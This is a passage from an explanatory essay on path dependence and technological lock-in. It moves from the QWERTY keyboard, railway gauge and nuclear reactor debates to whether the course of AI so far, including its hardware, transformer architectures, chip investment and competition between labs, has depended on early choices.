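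Governments can also order everyone to switch together, as Sweden's Parliament did. Pierson gives Britain's adoption of metric units as an example, but he thinks such orders work mostly when the main obstacle is coordination and switching is fairly easy. Even where switching is hard, he expects change to continue within limits until something disrupts whatever sustains the old arrangement.

### Can foresight and ownership prevent bad lock-ins?

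In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), the economists Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three degrees of path dependence and argued that it is common but seldom shows that a market has failed.

| Degree | What it means |
|---|---|
| First | An early choice has lasting effects, but no better choice was available |
| Second | Another choice would have been better, but nobody could have known it at the time |
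| Third | People knew, or could have found out, that a better outcome was achievable at an acceptable cost, but they did not achieve it |

Only third-degree path dependence, they argued, contradicts the standard economic view that rational people reach efficient outcomes. They knew of no convincing example.

Liebowitz and Margolis used the example in which payoffs lead everyone to choose A to explain why such cases should be rare. If people know the payoffs and benefit from later adoptions, they can see that B will be better once more than thirty people use it, and they can all choose B from the start. If each person benefits only from earlier adoptions, anyone who knows that payoffs will rise would rather wait for others to adopt first, which is a different problem with the example.

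Ownership can solve both problems. If A and B are towns, and the payoffs go to firms that locate there, the owner of B's land can offer cheap leases to the first firms and charge later ones more. With a hundred firms expected, A's owner could afford to spend up to 1,450 to attract them and B's owner up to 1,750, so B's owner can outbid A's. (Liebowitz and Margolis give 2,090 for B, but the payoffs in Puffert's version of the table add up to 1,750.) A patent holder could do the same for a technology by selling it below cost at first.

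The worse option can beat a known better one only if adopters consider just their own immediate payoff and anyone who knows more fails to profit from it. Liebowitz and Margolis consider these conditions very restrictive. Their argument is persuasive when a technology has one owner who has plenty of money and a good idea of its future value. In the example, the owner of B would have to spend about 63 points at the start to secure a total gain of about 300.

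Early decisions still matter when technologies have owners, but many small choices are replaced by the strategies of a few owners, who may misjudge the future or run out of money. This contest resembles Capoccia and Kelemen's account of politics more than Arthur's example of equal drivers on an island.

### Replies from the defenders of path dependence

Puffert agrees that foresight matters but argues that people usually lack it when a technology is new. Kenneth Arrow, a Nobel laureate in economics, had already observed that Arthur's approach applies when people's expectations rest on limited information. Adopters and suppliers may both believe that A will remain better, and by the time they learn otherwise, it may be too late to switch. Liebowitz and Margolis would call this second-degree path dependence and deny that anyone acted inefficiently. But this path dependence still explains why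 people use A, and its effects last just as long.

Arthur (1989) found in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that rational expectations about what later adopters will choose can strengthen the tendency to lock in. People who expect a technology to win have a reason to adopt it immediately. Pierson adds that nobody can patent a country's basic economic institutions and collect the long-term gains from improving them. Liebowitz and Margolis's remedy depends on property rights and capital markets, which they take for granted.

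David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, objects that the classification sorts outcomes by their efficiency, whereas path dependence is a property of the process that leads to them. He also thinks the third degree is close to incoherent if it describes a situation that everyone would gain by leaving, even after all the costs of organising the move. Rational people would soon leave such a situation, so it is not surprising that economists can't find lasting examples.

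Liebowitz and Margolis regard an old technology as efficient if replacing it would cost more than the change is worth. David's better argument against them is that an earlier decision may be the reason replacement costs so much. His example is the millennium bug, the risk that software would malfunction when the year 2000 arrived. *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (David, 1999) put the likely cost of repairs at $300 billion. The repairs may well have been efficient by then, but programmers could have avoided much of the expense by choosing another date format decades earlier.

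The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey replied that even $300 billion was small compared with the world economy, and asked for evidence that such losses are large. David answered that critics who presume the losses are small should also have to support that presumption. Both positions are reasonable, since theory can show that a costly lock-in is possible but not how often one occurs. Puffert also points out that even when the total gain is the same whichever standard wins, the outcome can matter a great deal to some people, such as the owners of a company whose standard loses.

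Under David's own test for path dependence, a historian should show that several stable paths were available and that nobody chose among them mainly because of the later consequences now being studied. The outcome need not be inefficient, and the choice may have been entirely sensible for other reasons. This test is narrower than the idea of a critical juncture, which also covers cases where leaders deliberately set a lasting course. David adds that a realistic history will usually contain a series of such branching points, and that a single decisive one is an idealisation.

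Arthur advised governments to keep options open for longer than impatient buyers and sellers would, while learning more about the alternatives. Waiting has drawbacks, and it helps only if useful information arrives before the market commits to one technology. In his example, that information would not arrive without intervention, because B overtakes A only after about thirty people have adopted it, and nobody wants to be among the first to do so. Arthur suggested that a government could pay people to try promising but unpopular technologies, though he warned that exploring many of them would be expensive.

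## How often are technologies locked in, and how do they escape?

The value of paying to keep alternative technologies available depends on how often markets would otherwise settle on a poor one and how hard that is to undo. Economists have argued about this since the 1980s, mostly over the typewriter keyboard layout.

### The QWERTY dispute

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the QWERTY layout to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. In his machine, metal bars carrying the letters swung up and struck the paper from below. The bars tended to jam when typists struck keys in quick succession, and typists could not see the damage until they lifted the carriage. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys, which had started in alphabetical order. In 1873 the arms maker E. Remington and Sons took over production. The machine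 cost $125 and sold badly, and in 1880 the United States probably had little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters.

Some rival typewriters soon had no typebars, so they didn't need a layout that prevented jams. Several used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. But by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, and within a decade the main makers of machines without typebars were offering it too.

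David attributed this to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was adapted to Remington's keyboard from the start. Typists wanted to learn the layout most offices had, and offices wanted machines most typists could use. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, because a typist could take the skill to another firm. Typists could not easily change their habits, but manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so they switched to the layout typists already knew.

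He concluded that competition had standardised the industry too early and on "the wrong system". His evidence was a comparison with the keyboard layout that August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented in 1936. US Navy experiments had reportedly shown that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days.

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. They compared the Navy's report on the Dvorak keyboard with later trials. In *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), they recount searching for the report in the Navy Library, the Library of Congress and the National Archives before finding a copy with Dvorak International.

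| Trial | Typists on Dvorak | Typists on QWERTY |
|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 1944 | 14 typists became 75 percent faster after 83 hours | 18 typists became 28 percent faster |
| General Services Administration, 1956 | 10 typists took well over 100 hours to regain their old speed, then improved more slowly than the QWERTY group | 10 typists of matching skill improved faster |
| Western Electric, 1973 | 6 typists were 2.6 percent faster than before after 104 hours | No comparison group |
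| Oregon State University, 1978 | Typists reached up to 97.6 percent of their old speed after 100 hours | No comparison group |

The Navy trial compared the Dvorak typists' first test with their last, but compared the average of the QWERTY typists' first four tests with the average of their last four, which hides some of their improvement. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the change to the starting scores alone had cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half, so the true gain was probably around 50 percent. That is still below the Dvorak typists' 75 percent, but the Navy's report doesn't explain how the QWERTY typists were chosen or whether their machines were in equally good condition. Dvorak, who owned the patent, was also the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies, and the professor who ran the 1956 trial reported that Dvorak had conducted the Navy's experiment himself.

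The 1956 trial had better controls but only ten typists in each group. Dvorak has a modest lead in studies of hand and finger movements. Liebowitz and Margolis cited three estimates, which the economist Neil Kay lists as 2.3, 5 and 6.2 percent in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011). Norman and Fisher's *Why Alphabetic Keyboards Are Not Easy to Use* puts the advantage at around 5 percent, although Puffert reports that Norman later estimated 10 percent. The often-repeated range of 2 to 6 percent may therefore be slightly low, but no credible trial supports the Navy's claim about ten days.

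A gain of this size would seldom justify retraining. Suppose a typist spends 100 hours regaining their old speed and then types 5 percent faster. They need about 2,000 hours of typing, roughly a year of full-time work, to make up the lost time. With a gain of 2.3 percent, they need more than two years. Liebowitz and Margolis are therefore probably right that experienced typists should stay with QWERTY.

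Beginners, by contrast, have no old habits to replace and could benefit from Dvorak's extra speed from the start. Kay points out that a product 2 to 6 percent better than its rivals would normally be expected to beat them unless something blocked it. David described such an obstacle, which is that a beginner who learned Dvorak would have had trouble finding an office with the right machine.

### Why Sholes chose that layout

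Kay also explained the layout as a way to reduce jamming. Sholes's machine had 44 typebars hanging in a circle, and neighbouring bars were the most likely to jam. Numbers and punctuation could separate some of the 26 letters, but others had to be neighbours, and for these Sholes appears to have chosen letters that rarely occur together in English, such as H and N. Kay tested this in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* by counting how often a typist copying *A Tale of Two Cities* would strike two neighbouring bars in succession, using the arrangement of an 1896 Remington.

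| Layout | Risky letter pairs in the novel | Average interval between them |
|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | 158 | 860 words |
| Dvorak | 5,099 | 27 words |
| Alphabetical | 9,649 | 14 words |

The comparison is a little unfair to Dvorak because he was not designing for an 1890s machine. But the QWERTY figure is so low that it is unlikely to be due to chance, and it contradicts the popular story that Sholes wanted to slow typists down.

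Kay's view of what this means for path dependence has changed. In 2011 he thought his results strongly supported David and Arthur. By 2013 he credited QWERTY's success to technical merit instead of historical accident. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) deny that its survival is path dependent. They point out that QWERTY still dominates even though anyone can now rearrange a computer's keys with free software. They also argue that QWERTY makes typists alternate hands efficiently, though they tested this on only fifteen common letter combinations.

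Kay's earlier interpretation is more convincing. QWERTY's advantage was specific to a type of typewriter that began to disappear around 1900, when manufacturers moved to machines that printed where the typist could see. The newer machines still jammed, but for a different reason, and computers have no typebars. A layout that survives long after the problem it solved has gone is a good example of path dependence, even if its inventor had excellent reasons for choosing it. Software can rearrange the keys, but users would still have to relearn how to type and would still find QWERTY on their colleagues' keyboards.

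How QWERTY won in the 1890s is less certain. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that it did not win because of a single famous typing contest in 1888, contrary to some popular accounts. In Reason, they describe a demonstration in Brooklyn a few months later, where Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different layout. They also argue that rival manufacturers could have trained typists themselves. Puffert replies that the two gave no evidence that manufacturers did so while QWERTY was becoming dominant, whereas David had shown that independent schools and manuals were teaching QWERTY. It probably won through a mix of fewer jams and more trained typists, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

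### Railway gauge and coal wagons

Railway gauge, the distance between the two rails of a track, is a clearer case of chance with lasting effects. More than half the world's railways use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches. Puffert traces it to the horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle where the engineer George Stephenson gained his early experience. Stephenson kept the same gauge for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became a model for railways in Britain, continental Europe and North America. A rival team had bid for the contract with a gauge of 5 feet 6 inches, so the railway's directors could have had a different gauge by hiring that team instead.

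Technical merit can't easily explain the result. From the late 1830s many engineers wanted wider tracks, which left more room for powerful locomotives. By the 1860s others preferred narrow ones, which could follow tight curves through rugged country. Each new region tended to adopt the gauge its first engineers favoured, and later lines matched the ones they connected to. North America had six gauges in widespread use by the 1870s. Where countries later settled on a single gauge, they always chose one of the earliest. Puffert concludes that no significant part of the world has escaped the effects of its early history.

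Many engineers today would choose a wider railway gauge if they could start again, but they don't think the gain would justify conversion. Differences between gauges have cost much more than the use of a narrower one, because goods and passengers have to change trains or wait for special arrangements wherever two gauges meet. Puffert says these differences arose because the builders of local lines did not expect their lines to become part of a continental network.

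Britain's small coal wagons probably caused larger losses. Economists had complained about them since at least 1915, when Thorstein Veblen called them "silly little bobtailed carriages". Peter Scott, cited by Puffert, estimated that modern wagons owned by the railways would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent and earned society a return of about 24 percent a year. But the collieries owned many of the old wagons, and the law required railways either to carry them at set rates or to compensate their owners. A railway would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. Britain replaced them only after nationalising the railways and mines following the Second World War.

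Another historian, Van Vleck, had defended the small wagons as convenient for small deliveries, but Scott found that few customers benefited. If Scott is right, the wagons are a strong candidate for an avoidable lock-in, of which Liebowitz and Margolis knew no convincing example. Puffert is more cautious, because Scott did not work out whether the savings would have justified the cost of changing the law and the ownership of the wagons.

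### Reactors designed for submarines

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the core and slows the neutrons. The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that this design owed its lead to the Cold War. According to Puffert's summary, engineers adapted it from nuclear submarine reactors, and the government rushed it into civilian use because demonstrating a peaceful use for nuclear technology mattered more politically than finding the most efficient design. Each plant then gave engineers more experience with the design, which made it the sensible choice for the next one.

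A few powerful people made the early decisions here with a clear purpose. In that respect, the case resembles a critical juncture more than Stephenson's choice does. Their purpose had little to do with the cost of electricity decades later, but their decisions still shaped the industry.

Cowan also saw scientific and engineering reasons to think that other designs might have been better with equal development. This is much harder to test than a claim about keyboards, because researchers can train twenty typists and time them but can't give a neglected reactor decades of operating experience. Liebowitz and Margolis describe a later model of Cowan's in which each trial of a technology improves it and reduces uncertainty about how good it is. People may therefore stop testing an alternative before they know its merits. The history gives good reason to think light water's lead was path dependent,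 but it doesn't establish that the world ended up with a worse reactor.

### Trying to get people stuck in a laboratory

Experimenters can avoid this difficulty by deciding in advance which option is worse. In *The Quest for QWERTY*, Hossain and Morgan (2009) had groups of four choose repeatedly between two competing platforms. Each group had two players of one type and two of another, like buyers and sellers choosing a marketplace. Players earned more when their platform had more people of the other type and fewer of their own.

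Each run lasted fifteen periods. For the first five, all four people had to use the same platform, usually the worse one. A rival platform then appeared, and they could choose freely. In one version, after access fees, each person earned 9 points a period if all four were on the better platform and 7 if all four were on the worse one. Anyone who moved alone earned only 1, so staying was the better choice as long as everyone else stayed.

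Eighty people took part in the experiment, according to Hossain's university, HKUST (2010). Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) quotes the experimenters' summary that no group got stuck on the worse platform in sixty runs. Even when the better platform arrived late and cost more to join, it had 90 percent of the market after four periods. A follow-up, *Competing Matchmakers* (Hossain, Minor and Morgan, 2011), again found that markets moved to the more efficient platform when the platforms differed mainly in quality.

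Even if every run was independent, zero in sixty is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5 percent. A larger concern is that the result may depend on the particular payoffs. Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment in Norway and got almost the same result. They then raised a single payoff. In the version described above, someone on the worse platform with two trading partners and no competitor now earned 19 points instead of 8. Players could earn this payoff only when the group had not yet agreed on a platform, and the change gave nobody a new reason to leave the better platform once everyone was there. Yet the better platform's share fell below 30 percent in the last ten periods.

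These groups were not locked in either, since people kept switching and did not settle on one platform. In the final run, 27 percent of choices differed from the same person's previous choice, compared with 4 percent under the original payoffs. Heggedal and Helland also found that starting on the worse platform made people roughly 10 percentage points less likely to choose the better one later, although this effect was less certain under the original payoffs.

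The experiments are good evidence that a head start and shared expectations often fail to keep four well-informed people on a bad platform. They are much weaker evidence about typewriters or railways, because participants could see the payoffs and could switch platforms every period without retraining or replacing anything. David's explanation of QWERTY relied on skills that were expensive to replace, and the experiments did not include that expense.

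### Clean and dirty cars

Past choices can also affect which technologies people try to improve. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues studied this in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, using car-industry patents from 80 countries over several decades. They counted patents on internal combustion engines as "dirty" and those on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as "clean".

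Companies tended to keep innovating in the kind of technology that they, or other companies around them, had worked on before. A manufacturer surrounded by engine research was therefore likely to do more of it, even if its own managers had no particular attachment to engines. But when companies faced higher fuel prices, including tax, they produced more patents for clean technologies and fewer for dirty ones.

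This means research can be path dependent and still respond to prices. It also suggests that a tax's effect could grow over time, because each new clean patent makes later ones more likely. For the same reason, a government that waits has more engine research to overcome. Aghion and colleagues simulated how much carbon taxes would have to rise for clean technologies to overtake dirty ones. The simulation depends on past patterns continuing, and patents measure inventions rather than which cars people buy.

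### Why famous cases can't give a frequency

No one can use these examples to calculate how often lock-in happens. David admitted in 1985 that his story "does not establish how much of the world works this way". Economists noticed QWERTY because it looked strange. Historians have much less to explain when a market moves smoothly from a worse product to a better one, so a collection of famous cases will exaggerate how often markets make lasting mistakes.

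Hossain and Morgan were struck by how few modern examples of lock-in there were, and by how many textbooks relied on QWERTY and the contest between the Betamax and VHS video formats. The video example is weak because Betamax's early cassettes were too short to record a full American football game, though many people believed it was the better format. Puffert thinks Liebowitz and Margolis showed that Betamax was not better for home users. He still accepts evidence that VHS's early lead helped it gain more ground, as suppliers backed the format they expected to win.

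The evidence is also biased toward undercounting lock-ins, because nobody can prove that a promising technology was better if it died before anyone developed it. Some of the worst lock-ins may therefore be impossible to identify. Critics of path dependence also choose their examples. In Reason, Liebowitz and Margolis point out that the operating system DOS replaced CP/M and that Windows then replaced DOS, but neither a list of successful replacements nor a list of failures can show how often lock-in happens.

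A fair estimate of how often lock-in happens would start with a list of competing technologies drawn up before anyone knew which would win. Among these cases, Puffert's history of railway gauge comes closest because it covers most of the world. Early choices of gauge persisted nearly everywhere, but railways need compatibility far more than most products do. Early choices probably often have lasting effects when users must connect their equipment or share skills. Large losses that someone could have avoided at a reasonable cost are much harder to find, and the coal wagons are the best candidate here.

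### Ways out

The best way to end a lock-in depends on what is keeping the old technology in place. If the main obstacle is incompatible equipment, an adapter may be enough, since it lets people use the less popular option and stay compatible with everyone else. Apple's IIc computer had a built-in switch that converted its keyboard from QWERTY to Dvorak. In 1985 David doubted that people would use it much, and Dvorak has remained rare. The switch gave typists a Dvorak keyboard, but they still had to learn the layout. Adapters can also make a costly mixture of standards easier to live with, which gives each side less reason to convert.

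When a new generation of technology gives people a reason to replace their equipment, the old leader has less of an advantage. Electronics companies avoided another contest like the one between VHS and Betamax by agreeing on common standards for CDs and DVDs before selling them. But a new generation may also preserve part of the old one, because designers often make switching easier by keeping some of the old product's features. According to Reason, people who moved from DOS to Windows could keep hardware they would have had to discard if they had bought a Macintosh. QWERTY survived the move to visible typewriters, electric typewriters and then computers because typists could use their existing skills on each new machine.

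Users can also agree to switch together. North American railways standardised their gauge fairly quickly once long-distance traffic grew, partly because large companies had combined many lines and partly because independent railways cooperated. Coordinating a switch is easier before each network gets large. Spain's gauge has become more of a burden as its economy has integrated with the rest of Europe, but Puffert reports that an estimated cost of $5 billion had prevented conversion.

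The low introductory prices that Liebowitz and Margolis recommended can also start a switch to a better technology, but only if somebody owns that technology. They could not have worked for a wider railway gauge, for example, because nobody owned the idea.

Lock-in sometimes ends because the old technology stops working well. Farmers who want to control pests with predatory insects often can't do so while their neighbours spray chemicals, because the spray drifts and kills the insects. Whole districts can therefore get stuck with one method. Puffert describes research by Cowan and Philip Gunby, who found that new pests and growing resistance to pesticides had sometimes broken these local lock-ins.

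Governments can help people switch technologies by changing prices, as with fuel taxes, or by changing the rules and ownership that keep an old technology in use. Government action was both part of the problem and the remedy for Britain's coal wagons, which nineteenth-century regulation had helped to protect. But a government can also order people to switch to something no better. Galbraith and Kay report that the Navy ordered several thousand Dvorak typewriters after its trial, but the Treasury blocked the purchase. By 1954 the federal government was considering the Dvorak layout for all its typists, but it commissioned the 1956 trial before deciding, and kept QWERTY.

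## Has the course of AI so far depended on early choices?

In 1956 the US government could compare two keyboard layouts by testing typists on both. Nobody can run a similar trial for AI, because the systems researchers might have built instead don't exist. The evidence has to come from the history of the field and from how rival methods and companies are doing now.

The course of AI might have differed in which methods became dominant, when particular capabilities arrived, which organisations built them and what people used them for. One of these can change without the others. If another company had released the first popular chatbot in the same month, using the same method, only the builder would have been different.

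### Ideas that suited the chips

Nearly all of today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting a very large number of numerical weights until their outputs improve. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argued that neural networks owe their success partly to computer chips. An idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

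Hooker's main example is neural networks with many layers, which lost this lottery for decades before winning it. Researchers invented backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, in 1963, and others reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. By 1989, researchers had combined it with a type of network suited to images. The field still took about three decades to accept that networks with many layers were promising.

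Ordinary processors were a large part of the problem. They handle complicated instructions well, but data has to pass through a single channel between the processor and its memory. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which is much faster on a chip that can do many simple calculations at once. Graphics processing units (GPUs), developed for video games and animation, could do this, and researchers began using them for neural networks in the 2000s. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

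Engineers had tried to build parallel computers for AI much earlier. But most of the machines they completed in the 1980s suited programs that followed logical rules, and the neural-network chips of the 1990s were too expensive to keep improving without a consumer market. Gamers later provided that market for GPUs. For AI research, gamers' demand for better graphics was a small event in Arthur's sense, because nobody forecasting the future of neural networks in 1985 would have thought to include it.

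Programming languages had a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s, AI students were expected to master LISP or Prolog, which were good for writing logical rules but awkward for neural networks. Hooker doubts that the long popularity of rule-based AI can be separated from how well it suited these languages.

Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. One of her later examples is the capsule network, a design for recognising images. In 2019 Paul Barham and Michael Isard reported that its unusual operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. The hardware therefore hindered researchers who tried capsule networks, but the design might have disappointed them on any chip. Neural networks also eventually succeeded after losing out earlier, so their history shows a long delay and not a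 permanent lock-in.

### Chips and architectures in 2026

Hooker expected specialised chips to make unusual ideas even more expensive to try. In 2020 a new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop, and it made economic sense only if its intended use would last more than three years. Designers therefore concentrated on methods that already had commercial uses. Those methods had increasing returns, because they became cheaper to run, which gave people another reason to choose them.

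Nvidia, the largest maker of GPUs for AI, is still well ahead. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, with Google's and Amazon's making up much of the rest. But customers can evidently use other chips. At the end of 2025 Google held more AI computing power than any other company, mainly because of the chips it designs itself. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) reports that Amazon had roughly 500,000 of its own Trainium2 chips running for Anthropic by October 2025, and that OpenAI had also agreed to use Amazon's chips. Amazon plans to make a later version of Trainium compatible with Nvidia's connecting hardware, so that customers can combine the two.

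Switching chip suppliers doesn't necessarily make it easier to use a different AI method. Google's chips, like Nvidia's, are very good at multiplying tables of numbers, so a researcher whose idea needs some other operation gains little from competition between the two companies.

The transformer is the established leader among methods. Researchers at Google introduced this neural-network design in 2017, and most large language models since then have used it. It splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and uses a mechanism called attention to let each token draw directly on the ones before it. The number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length quadruples it. Two families of alternatives, linear attention and state space models, condense earlier text into a memory of fixed size. This requires less computation for long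 documents, but the model can no longer look up each earlier token separately.

*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined 59 model releases from 14 families, up to September 2026. It found that designs remained varied and that developers were increasingly combining different types of layer in one model. Jamba, for instance, has about one layer of full attention for every seven layers of Mamba, a state space design. The paper also compared 11 high-performing open-weight models and found that direct look-up of earlier tokens had a persistent role.

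Developers have therefore adopted the alternatives mostly as replacements for parts of the transformer. This is less clear for the most capable models, because Tan and colleagues chose their sample by hand and could classify only designs that developers had disclosed.

Some methods make it easier to switch from transformers to another design. Engineers can replace some of a trained transformer's attention layers with a more efficient kind, then train the altered model to imitate the original. This avoids repeating all of the original training, but it is useful only for designs similar enough to the transformer to reuse much of what it learned.

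A more distant alternative is text diffusion, in which a model repeatedly refines a whole passage instead of adding one token at a time. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, even if it would be better in the long run. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) is more hopeful about researchers' influence, and recommends writing algorithms for new kinds of hardware before they are widely available, to give manufacturers a reason to produce them. This has worked for modest changes. Chip designers began to support networks with many of their weights removed once researchers broadly agreed that such networks could work. Manufacturers can't be as sure of future sales when few people believe in an idea yet.

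### The software engineering lottery

AI now writes a large share of new software. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) extends Hooker's argument to AI programming tools. In what Schieferdecker calls the software engineering lottery, organisations' existing skills, code, tests and development tools affect which kinds of AI programming succeed. If most programmers use one type of AI agent, companies have reason to organise their work around it, and toolmakers have reason to support it.

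She also describes a "software production lock-in". A company might easily replace a finished program but find it hard to replace the AI system that produces all its programs. By then the company's instructions, automated tests, internal documents and employees' habits may be suited to one supplier's model.

Schieferdecker supports this mainly by analogy with cloud computing, where researchers have found that proprietary interfaces make it hard to change providers. She doesn't measure how often companies get stuck with an AI supplier. AI itself could weaken the effect she describes, because an AI agent that writes software cheaply can rewrite a company's tests and connections for another supplier's system. Lock-in seems most likely where a supplier keeps important records in a form that customers can't take with them. Open interfaces, which she recommends for Europe, would reduce that risk.

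### Thirty-year leases and short-lived chips

Buildings and power supplies are more obvious commitments. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items.

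The chips inside those buildings become outdated much sooner. In December 2025, when Trainium2 was still in heavy use, Amazon announced Trainium4, which it said would perform some common calculations at least three times as fast as Trainium3. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so older chips quickly become a small part of the total. The table shows how quickly their share shrinks, assuming steady growth and that nobody retires any chips.

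| Growth in total capacity | Share at least 1 year old | Share at least 2 years old | Share at least 3 years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold a year | 30% | 9% | 3% |
| Doubling each year | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| 30 percent a year | 77% | 59% | 46% |

If every buyer switched to a new kind of chip and factories could supply it, that kind would provide about 70 percent of all capacity within a year at the recent growth rate, but only about 23 percent if capacity grew 30 percent a year. Rapid growth has therefore made it relatively easy to change the world's stock of chips, and the choices buyers make shortly before growth slows could last longer than earlier ones.

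A 30-year lease on a data centre commits the tenant to paying for a large, centralised site, but not to GPUs or transformers, because the building can house several generations of chips. The lease gives the company a reason to keep looking for profitable ways to use a lot of computing power. Power supplies can add to the commitment. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, count path dependence among the mechanisms that could worsen AI's environmental damage. They cite a McKinsey projection that data centres' demand for power will rise from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 in 2030.

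These investments probably affect who controls AI more than they affect how it works. The same five companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A new laboratory with a better idea may still have to rent computing power from one of them.

### Would someone else have made the same discoveries?

Allan Dafoe, who studied the history of technology before joining Google DeepMind, thinks people often exaggerate path dependence. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, he argued that AI breakthroughs tend to come when computing becomes cheap enough. They can't have much effect before then, and they are unlikely to come much later, because by that point any doctoral student can afford the experiments and somebody will make the discovery.

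The repeated invention of backpropagation fits this account, since it shows that the idea didn't depend on one person and that having it early wasn't enough. But the price of suitable computing also depended on particular events, such as the development of GPUs. If GPUs made training ten times cheaper, and the performance of ordinary processors at a given price kept doubling every two years, then without GPUs the same experiments would have become affordable a little under seven years later. If GPUs made training fifty times cheaper, the delay would have been about eleven years. These figures are only illustrative, and the delay could have been longer because progress in ordinary processors slowed down. They suggest that modern AI could have arrived a decade later but would still have arrived.

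Rival laboratories now match one another much faster than that. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but did not publish the details of its method. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said DeepSeek had independently found some of the same core ideas. By late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had models near the frontier, and the best models with downloadable weights were some months behind.

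This is good evidence that no single laboratory's decisions determine for long what AI can do. If OpenAI had abandoned o1, people would probably have had something like it within a year. It is weaker evidence that the methods were inevitable, because laboratories read the same papers, hire one another's staff and use similar chips. They can also train a model on a competitor's outputs, as OpenAI said DeepSeek had done. Railway companies in many countries also converged on Stephenson's gauge, because of an early accident. Convergence would be stronger evidence of inevitability if laboratories had reached the same capabilities with very different methods and hardware.

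Which company leads seems easier to change. Google researchers introduced the transformer, but OpenAI set off the boom when it launched ChatGPT in 2022, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) recounts. If Google had made a few decisions differently, it might have started the boom instead. It is harder to imagine a company leading without access to a great deal of money and computing power, so chance probably had more influence on which companies led than on what kind of company could lead.

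Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that much depends on the ideas and character of a few people at pivotal moments, and that he joined DeepMind partly to advise its founders. This is compatible with his view of breakthroughs, because even if a capability was going to arrive within a few years anyway, the people who build it first can still decide how carefully to test it.

### Competition and technological determinism

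In a 2015 article on technological determinism, Dafoe gives a more general explanation of why technology often seems to develop regardless of what anyone wants. Groups are free to ignore a new technology at first. If one group adopts it and gains a military or economic advantage, the others come under pressure to adopt it too, because otherwise they lose resources and influence to the first group. Over time, the technology spreads even if most people would have preferred to live without it.

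His main case is Japan. He says its Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, and for about two centuries Japan largely did without firearms. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to return with more ships. After about fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

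British electricity is a milder example, which Dafoe takes from the historian Thomas Hughes. Britain long relied on small local power systems that suited its tradition of local government. By the 1920s the cost had become too high, and in 1926 Parliament passed a law to create a national grid.

The mechanism explains why a company or country that gives up a profitable form of AI may achieve little if its rivals carry on. It explains less about how long the pressure takes to work. Japan's choice lasted about two hundred years, partly because the sea protected it, which is a long legacy by the standards used for critical junctures. The pressure also depends on rivalry, so it would weaken if all the main competitors accepted the same limit or if one of them became dominant.

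Competition can select only from the technologies that people have developed. In Arthur's example, buyers kept choosing the option that was better at the time and never found out that the other one would have overtaken it. AI companies under pressure to release a better model within months have a similar reason to improve the transformer instead of spending years on an untested alternative. Intense competition may therefore make powerful AI more certain to arrive while still letting chance influence which method companies use.

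Dafoe accepts that the scale of the question matters. Historians who study particular inventors and meetings usually find choices and dead ends, while those who study centuries find trends that nobody seems to control. He also reports the objection that describing AGI as inevitable discourages citizens from imagining anything else. He replies that people who want to change history need to know where their efforts are likely to have lasting effects. He thinks the start of a major investment is one such place, because people have not yet committed money and expertise to one path.

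### Is the direction of AI a choice?

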